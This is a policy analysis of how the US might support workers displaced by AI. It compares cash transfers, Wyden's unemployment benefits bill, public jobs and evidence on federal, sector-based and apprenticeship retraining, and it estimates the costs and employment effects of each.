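If one of OpenResearch's 1,000 recipients quit a warehouse job, the warehouse hired someone else, and total employment hardly changed. If everyone in the country got $1,000 a month, warehouses might have to raise wages or buy robots, and shops would have many more customers. Taxpayers would also have to pay $3.2 trillion. The trial could not measure these effects because it had few recipients and a nonprofit paid for it.

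The study also did not test what cash does for people who cannot find work. It ran from November 2020 to October 2023, while US unemployment fell from nearly 7% to under 4%. If there were ten applicants for every vacancy, a recipient who stopped looking for work would do little harm, because someone else would fill the job. But recipients might miss work much more if they had no jobs to go back to.

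Studies of payments to whole communities are more informative. In rural Kenya, Dennis Egger and colleagues studied one-time transfers of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households, in an experiment covering 653 villages where a lottery decided which villages got the money. Local economic activity rose by around $2.50 for each dollar paid, and prices barely changed. Businesses there had a lot of spare capacity, as American ones would in a slump. However, foreign donors funded the transfers, so Kenyans didn't pay higher taxes for them.

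In the 1970s, the Canadian town of Dauphin offered every household a guaranteed minimum income. David Calnitsky and Jonathan Latner estimated that the share of people in the labor force fell by 11 percentage points, much more than in trials that paid scattered individuals. They attributed about 30% of the fall to living in a town where everyone was eligible. People may find it easier to work less when their neighbors do too. If so, a national UBI would cost more at full employment than the trials suggest, but if jobs were scarce, its recipients would also be less lonely than those in the trials.

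### Wyden's unemployment benefits bill

Congress could improve targeted cash payments without waiting for better evidence on UBI. Senator Ron Wyden and three other Democrats, including Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, released the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act on 23 October 2026. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) describes it as draft legislation. A separate proposal would tax data center operators to help pay for assistance to workers.

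Under the text of the bill, the U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), every state would have to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits. The weekly amount would be:

weekly benefit = the smaller of (75% of average weekly pay in the worker's best recent quarter) and (the state's maximum)

Each state's maximum weekly benefit would have to be at least two-thirds of its average weekly wage. In a state where the average is $1,300, a worker laid off from a $60,000 job would get about $865 a week, or $22,500 over 26 weeks. Florida's maximum has long been $275 a week for as little as 12 weeks, a total of $3,300. States would have until January 2028 to comply.

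The 52 weeks of benefits would start only at 8.5% unemployment, so a designer whose occupation AI had eliminated would get the ordinary 26 weeks today. Blake says the bill's Transition Wages could add up to 26 more weeks during retraining, but also notes a report that this support could last two years. Officials would have to decide whose job AI had displaced. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* lists eligibility among the problems with a separate program for AI, and recommends strengthening benefits for everyone who loses a job.

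Many unemployed people get no benefits. Some never apply because the rules confuse them or the application is too complicated, according to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*. Others do not qualify. Wyden would create a jobseeker's allowance for people outside the ordinary system, such as gig workers. The allowance could also help new graduates, who usually have too little work history for unemployment insurance, if it covered them.

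Longer benefits lead some people to take longer to find work. Older American studies suggest that ten extra weeks of benefits add one or two weeks to the average spell of unemployment. This effect is modest, and probably smaller at 8.5% unemployment, when a person who finds work sooner often just takes a job that someone else would have filled.

### Combining cash and jobs

Cash could support people right after a layoff, and public jobs could go to those still out of work months later. Most people would find a job before then, so the fund could save its limited jobs for those who would otherwise stay unemployed. The cash would also support people while they wait for the Act's slow grants to create jobs.

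Edwards (2026) suggests letting workers choose public employment instead of unemployment benefits, perhaps through an expanded AmeriCorps, the federal national service program. If the government put the $26,000 it would have spent on a year of benefits toward an aide's job, the job would need $46,000 from the trust fund instead of $72,000, and the fund could pay for over 50% more aides. Each job would still cost the government $72,000 in total, and the fund would save nothing on workers whose benefits had already run out.

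Edwards considers health insurance the main obstacle to supporting people through long unemployment. Laid-off workers can usually keep their employer's plan, but they have to pay the employer's share of the premium as well as their own. An average family plan costs about $27,000 a year, or $520 a week, which is 60% of even the $865 a week under Wyden's bill. The Act's jobs come with coverage, so some parents would take one instead of benefits just for the insurance. Subsidizing insurance for the unemployed would let them decide based on the job itself.

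Governments can also combine cash with the jobs people already have. Wyden's bill includes a section on short-time compensation, an existing program that replaces part of workers' lost wages when an employer cuts hours instead of laying people off. Suppose AI reduces the work at a firm of 100 people by a fifth. The firm could lay off 20 of them, who would each claim $865 a week, or $17,300 in total. Or it could move everyone to a four-day week, and the same $17,300 would give each person $173 toward the $231 they lost each week. All 100 would keep their jobs and about 95% of their pay. This is a good way to get through a slump, and is similar to Tabarrok's extra holidays. If the work never came back, it would mostly delay the layoffs unless the firm and its staff accepted the shorter week permanently.

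None of these arrangements would help someone who cannot work at all. That person needs disability benefits and possibly visits from an aide whose wages the Act would fund.

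## Public jobs compared with retraining

Retraining teaches unemployed people new skills for jobs that employers already offer. A course might cost $10,000, a tenth of the yearly cost of a public job, and a trainee who finds work needs no further public money. But retraining cannot lead to a job if employers aren't hiring.

### Too few skills or too few jobs

Suppose a town has 100 job seekers and 60 vacancies. Forty of the job seekers have the skills to fill 40 of the vacancies. The other 20 vacancies are for nurses and electricians, and none of the job seekers is qualified for them.

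| | Employed | Unfilled vacancies | Still unemployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| 20 people retrain | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| 60 people retrain | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| 40 public jobs, no retraining | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 people retrain, plus 40 public jobs | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The first 20 people to retrain fill posts that would otherwise stay empty. After that, more training only changes who gets the 60 jobs. Public jobs alone employ more people but leave the hospital short of nurses. Employing everyone costs $200,000 once for the courses and $4 million a year for the public jobs.

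Over several years, retraining would also add vacancies, because employers tend to expand where skilled people are available. A builder who finds an electrician, for example, can also hire a drywall crew. This happens much less in a slump, when employers lack customers as well as staff.

Rep. Greg Casar expects AI to cause a shortage of jobs. In his op-ed, he compares funding only training during mass unemployment to "offering swimming lessons to passengers of the Titanic". In this analogy, training would not create jobs, just as swimming lessons would not have added lifeboats. In the interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog, he objects to a "sole focus on job training", not to retraining itself. Up to a fifth of the Act's trust fund could pay for retraining.

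Vacancy figures would show whether he is right. If AI causes a shortage of jobs, unemployment will rise while vacancies fall. Newly qualified nurses and electricians failing to find work would also point to a shortage. If skills are the main problem, unemployment and vacancies will rise together, and pay will grow fastest in occupations employers cannot fill. At the worst point after the 2008 financial crisis, the US had more than six unemployed people for every vacancy. In early 2022 it had two vacancies for every unemployed person, and in 2025 roughly one.

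So far the evidence does not fully support either account. Unemployment is low, but Sperling and Waldman point out that the hiring rate is as low as it was after the Great Recession. Employers are keeping their staff but hiring few new people, which is hard on anyone already looking for work. Construction and care still have many vacancies. A laid-off analyst may find few analyst jobs even though the economy as a whole lacks people who can do the work available.

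### The national trial of federal job training

Rohit Kumar of the accounting firm PwC says the federal government has a long history of retraining programs, "none of it very good" (Leddy, *Republicans hesitant on AI taxes, says expert*). The largest trial partly supports him. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Fortson, Rotz and colleagues, 2017) evaluated the two main federal programs, one for adults in general and one for "dislocated" workers, mostly people who have been laid off. Both programs now run under WIOA. The trial took place under the previous law, but the services are similar.

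From late 2011 to early 2013, the researchers randomly assigned more than 34,000 job seekers in 28 areas to one of three groups. The first could use only basic services, such as job listings. The second could also get help from staff, including career counseling and skills assessments. The third could get all of this plus federal money for training.

Over the next 30 months, people who could get training money were no more likely to have a job, and earned no more, than those who could get only staff help. Only 41% of those who trained for a specific occupation found work in it.

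However, the trial was a weak test of training. Half of the people with access to federal training money enrolled in a course, but so did 41% of those who got only staff help, who paid for it themselves or found other funding. If a course raised a trainee's pay by $4,000 a year, that nine-point gap would raise the group's average by only $360, which the trial could easily have missed. *Understanding the New Evaluation of WIA* (Wilson 2019), a reply from the National Skills Coalition, which advocates for training, argues that the study does not settle whether skills training works. That is right about the courses, but the result still counts against the federal programs, which paid for training for 31% of the group and raised enrollment by only nine points. More than two-thirds of the trainees they funded would apparently have found a course anyway, much as a county might use a federal grant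 to pay aides it already employs.

Help from staff looked better, raising earnings by 20% in the survey and 7% in official wage records, although it came to only about 27 extra minutes of personal assistance per person. The lower figure is more believable because the records cover everyone in the trial and do not depend on memory, and it is still a large gain for such a cheap service.

Some of that gain may have come at other job seekers' expense. In a French trial covering 235 areas, Bruno Crépon and colleagues varied the share of young job seekers who got intensive help. Those who got it found stable jobs sooner, partly by taking jobs that others would have gotten, and this displacement was greater where the labor market was weak. The American trial also took place in a weak labor market, with unemployment at about 8%, and many areas ran out of training money. Fortson and colleagues caution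 that a stronger economy or more funding might have changed the results.

### Workers who lost their jobs to imports

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) offered training and longer unemployment benefits to people who lost their jobs to foreign competition, until Congress let it lapse in 2022. It is the closest precedent for retraining people who have lost their jobs to AI.

Researchers disagree about how well TAA worked. In 2012, a team from the research firm Mathematica found that, four years on, participants were earning about $3,300 a year less than similar unemployed people who had not joined. Benjamin Hyman, an economist who also worked on the wage insurance study, estimated that approval raised a worker's earnings by about $50,000 over ten years. His method relied on differences between the government investigators who decided whether each layoff qualified. Some were more lenient than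 others, so workers' chances of getting help depended partly on who handled their case, which had nothing to do with their prospects.

His method is more convincing, because people who chose to join TAA may have had worse prospects than the people in Mathematica's comparison group. But even in his study, the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of the decade. Skills could lose their value even faster if AI keeps taking over new kinds of work.

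Few eligible workers used Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). Tax Foundation analysts writing in Fortune (2026) mainly blame the difficulty of proving that trade caused a particular layoff. A program for AI layoffs would have the same problem, which Congress could avoid by offering training to anyone who has been out of work for several months.

### Training with employers in one industry

The best results come from sector-based programs, which train people for one industry with help from employers hiring in it. In a review of randomized trials, the economist Lawrence Katz and colleagues found that these programs raised earnings by 10% to 40% after training.

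Year Up gives young adults six months of classes and a six-month internship at a large company. It costs about $28,000 per person, and for several years participants earned roughly $8,000 a year more than the control group. Project QUEST in San Antonio, which mostly trains people for health care jobs, cost about $11,000 per person and raised yearly earnings by around $5,000.

These programs choose occupations with vacancies, and employers help design the courses and trust the graduates. The programs also help with problems, such as child care and transport, that might make someone drop out. They screen applicants carefully, and in WorkAdvance, a trial of four such programs, only about one in five got in. The trial compared people who had all passed the screening, so the screening does not explain the gains, but the other four in five might have gained much less.

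These programs are hard to expand partly because they are selective and partly because the number of openings is limited. A program that places 200 technicians a year in a city with 500 vacancies could not place 2,000. To grow, it would also need many more staff who know local employers well, and those relationships take years to build.

The federal government tried something similar on a larger scale with its Health Profession Opportunity Grants, which trained low-income adults for health care jobs. In a randomized trial with more than 13,000 people, the grants increased the share who completed training, but three years later the treatment group earned no more on average than the control group. Many had trained as nursing assistants, a job that pays little more than home care.

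According to Katz and colleagues, the successful programs raised earnings largely by moving people into better-paid jobs, so they do more to reduce low pay than unemployment. Several also prepared people for entry-level office and IT support jobs, which AI now threatens. A program starting today would have to choose different occupations and find new employers.

### Retraining people whose jobs are exposed to AI

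*How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025), the best study of AI and retraining so far, compared people who took WIOA training between 2012 and 2024 with similar people who got only help looking for a job. For workers from occupations highly exposed to AI, training added about $1,000 per quarter to earnings before 2020 and $3,000 by 2022 to 2024. Most of that increase came from workers moving into occupations less exposed to AI.

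A gain of $12,000 a year is much larger than the national trial's results could support. Part of the difference may be motivation, since workers weren't randomly assigned to training, and those who commit to a course may be more determined than those who ask for help with a résumé. Timing is probably another reason, because an earlier version of the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025), attributes the gains to the most recent years, "when labor markets were tightest". The study is therefore good evidence for retraining when vacancies are plentiful, but almost no evidence of how it would work in the mass unemployment that Casar fears.

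The earlier version also found that exposed workers who trained for AI-intensive occupations gained 29% less than those who chose more general training. A clerk, for example, may do better to train as a nurse than to learn to work with AI.

### From office work to trades and care

Many office workers could adapt without much help. Route Fifty's *Most workers at risk from AI can transition, report finds* (2026) describes a Brookings study of the 37.1 million Americans whose jobs are most exposed to AI. About 26.5 million work in occupations where workers have a high capacity to move to other work, while 6.1 million, mostly in clerical jobs, could struggle.

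The trades and care work are the obvious fields for retraining, since both have vacancies and AI cannot yet do much of the work. The table shows how pay would change, based on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' median pay figures for May 2024. A first-year apprentice is assumed to earn half of a qualified electrician's pay.

| Previous job | Home care aide ($34,900) | First-year apprentice electrician ($31,000) | Electrician or licensed practical nurse ($62,350) |
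|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary ($47,460) | −26% | −35% | +31% |
| Accountant ($81,680) | −57% | −62% | −24% |
| Software developer ($133,080) | −74% | −77% | −53% |

A secretary has the most to gain. Licensed practical nurses, who give basic medical care, usually train for about a year, and their median pay is far higher than what an aide hired under the Act would earn. Every option in the table would be a large pay cut for a software developer, so most developers would probably spend months looking for another technology job first. An accountant with a mortgage might do the same.

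A long course pays off only if the worker has enough working years left to recover the cost. In a study of laid-off workers in Washington State, Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan estimated that a year of community college raised women's long-term earnings by about 13% and men's by 9%. If a former secretary could earn $40,000 a year without retraining, a 13% increase would add $5,200. The year at college might cost her $45,000 in lost wages and tuition, which would take almost nine years to recover. The course would therefore be a good investment at 35 but a poor one at 60. Apprentice electricians earn a wage while they train, but contractors may hesitate to take on a 55-year-old who has never worked on a building site.

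About 8% of Americans move each year, compared with around 20% in the 1960s. Kumar doubts that displaced workers will move from West Virginia to Texas for jobs. Low mobility matters more for the trades, where demand depends on local construction, than for care, which every county needs.

Women hold more than nine in ten secretarial jobs but only about 3% of electricians' jobs, and men are a small minority of home care aides. Some people will take jobs mostly held by the other sex if the pay is good enough, as men have done in nursing, but few will do so for $35,000 a year.

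The Act would not solve these problems either. An accountant who refuses to retrain as an aide would probably also refuse a grant-funded job as an aide. The grants could instead pay the accountant to do a county's books or teach in a school, if local employers applied for funding for such jobs.

### Bills that would fund training

Senator Mark Kelly told Axios in *Mark Kelly* (2025) that retraining was the "biggest thing" for lawmakers to work on. His Make AI Work for Americans Act, introduced in September 2026, would tax digital advertising, AI use and the "excess profits" of AI companies, according to Roll Call. Congress would initially lend his fund $30 billion, five times the yearly revenue in the $6 billion example. The loan would avoid the long wait for the first tax receipts under Casar's bill. Kelly's fund would support small businesses and offer grants for paid "service-to-career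 pathways" into work that relies on human judgment and physical presence.

Kelly would also raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of a worker's wages for 26 weeks. That would help people pay their bills while they train, but the benefits might end too soon. In the national trial, a typical trainee enrolled near the end of the third month and finished about five months later, roughly two months after 26 weeks of benefits would have run out.

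Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act had no cosponsors when he introduced it, but unions support it. Randi Weingarten, president of the teachers' union AFT, praises the bill in Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026). The AFT also backs Casar's bill. A Teamsters local welcomes the Kelly bill's support for apprenticeships.

The *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, a U.S. Senate bill from two Republicans and two Democrats, would mainly improve the government's information about AI and jobs. It would have the government track layoffs in which AI is a substantial factor, produce better job forecasts and study a rapid retraining program, Osmonbekov reports. Better forecasts would help colleges avoid training people for jobs that AI is about to take. But a count of layoffs would miss slower hiring. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center,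 a free-market research group, considers slower hiring the likelier problem for young workers in occupations exposed to AI, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Aims to Map AI’s Impact on US Workforce*.

The AI Workforce Training Act, from Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would give companies a tax credit for 30% of what they spend on AI training, up to $2,500 per employee a year. Many companies already retrain staff without a credit. A Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey found that retraining staff was more common than laying them off among businesses that use AI in and around New York, according to CC Daily's *Retrained rather than replaced* (2025).

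Suppose a company already trains 1,000 employees at $2,000 each, and the credit persuades it to train 200 more. The government would pay $600 for each of the 1,200, or $720,000 in total. That is $3,600 for each extra person trained, more than the $2,000 the training costs. The credit would also not help people who have already lost their jobs.

A fourth bill is closer to the programs with the best results. Under the U.S. Senate's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* (2026), which the Virginia Democrat Mark Warner introduced in July, a national board would support training, including partnerships with employers in particular industries, and help employers retain staff. Expanding sector-based programs without weakening them would still be difficult.

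In a June 2026 poll for the progressive group Working Families Power, 85% of working-class voters supported large-scale retraining and apprenticeships for workers whose jobs AI changes, according to Common Dreams. That figure isn't comparable to the 54% who chose good jobs in the Blue Rose poll, because Blue Rose asked people to choose between policies, and a program is easier to support when no alternative is offered. Apprenticeships are also jobs, so many of the 85% may like Casar's approach as well.

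### Apprenticeships and paid service jobs

An apprentice earns a wage while learning from qualified workers. A Mathematica study of ten states found that apprentices earned about $6,600 more in the sixth year after enrolling than similar people who had not done an apprenticeship. The true gain may be smaller, because employers choose apprentices they expect to do well.

Apprenticeships need employers with work to do, so places disappear in a slump, just when more people want to retrain. The Act's grants could help. For example, a school district repairing its buildings could hire qualified electricians laid off by private builders and give each an apprentice. The apprentices would be ready for ordinary jobs when construction recovered, if the district had enough work to keep them for four or five years.

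Sperling and Waldman propose paid service jobs for people in their twenties. They describe a "Catch-22" in which AI makes experience more valuable while employers hire fewer of the beginners who need it. PYMNTS reports that Ken Clark, who runs a workforce agency in Indianapolis, testified that broken career paths are a greater long-term risk than widespread unemployment. AmeriCorps and similar national service programs offer about 75,000 places a year in tutoring, disaster relief and conservation. Sperling and Waldman want more places with better pay, and a system that could grow quickly if entry-level hiring got worse. Sperling also supports Kelly's bill, which he says would greatly expand national service jobs.

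The case for acting early is strong. People who graduate in a recession earn less for at least 10 to 15 years, according to a Stanford review that Sperling and Waldman cite. A year of useful work at the right time could therefore be worth much more than that year's pay. At an assumed $50,000 per place, doubling the 75,000 places would cost $3.75 billion a year, within the $4.8 billion left for grants in the $6 billion example.

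It is less clear that employers would value the experience. Sperling and Waldman cite cities that hired young people without degrees as COVID-19 trackers, then gave them other health work that led toward health careers. That worked because the new tasks were in a field that was hiring. A year of tutoring might help someone become a teacher, but would do less for a graduate whom law firms now reject because AI does the junior work. Britain's Future Jobs Fund is encouraging because its six-month jobs made young people more likely to find ordinary jobs afterwards. Service jobs would probably work best as one- or two-year posts with a qualification at the end, but the Act gives priority to permanent jobs.

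### Six billion dollars of training or jobs

At $10,000 per person, $6 billion would train 600,000 people, ten times the 60,000 jobs it could fund. That $6 billion is also more than three times what the adult and dislocated worker programs cost, which Mathematica puts at roughly $1.8 billion. But many trainees would have found a job without the training. In Card, Kluve and Weber's review, training raised employment by an average of 6.6 percentage points in the second year after a program. At that rate, 39,600 more of the 600,000 trainees would be in work.

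Some of those trainees would take jobs that other people would have filled, especially in a slump. By contrast, a larger share of public jobs adds to total employment when few employers are hiring. The table assumes that the gains from training last five years and that public jobs last only the year the money covers. The shares lost to other workers or employers are guesses.

| $6 billion spent once | 4% unemployment | Deep slump |
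|---|---|---|
| Extra trainees in work | 39,600 | 39,600 |
| Share who displace someone else | 25% | 90% |
| **Additional job-years from training** | **about 150,000** | **about 20,000** |
| Public jobs funded | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Share that are not additional | 50% | 10% |
| **Additional job-years from public jobs** | **30,000** | **54,000** |

At 4% unemployment, training would add more employment than public jobs if it raised trainees' employment by 1.3 percentage points. In the slump, training would have to raise their employment by 18 points, far above the average in the review.

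Federal training could miss even the lower target. If 22 of every 31 trainees would have found a course elsewhere, as in the national trial, the other nine would need a gain of about 4.6 points each to reach it. Many people also could not afford to study without an income. Paying each trainee $865 a week for six months would raise the cost to about $32,500 per trainee, so the same money would cover only 185,000 people.

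The table counts only employment, so it leaves out the higher pay that good training brings and the care and repairs that public workers would provide. It also doesn't account for differences in people's ability to retrain. A 58-year-old secretary in a town with few vacancies could need a public job even at 4% unemployment. A 25-year-old might do better to train as a nurse, even during a slump, if hospitals were still hiring.
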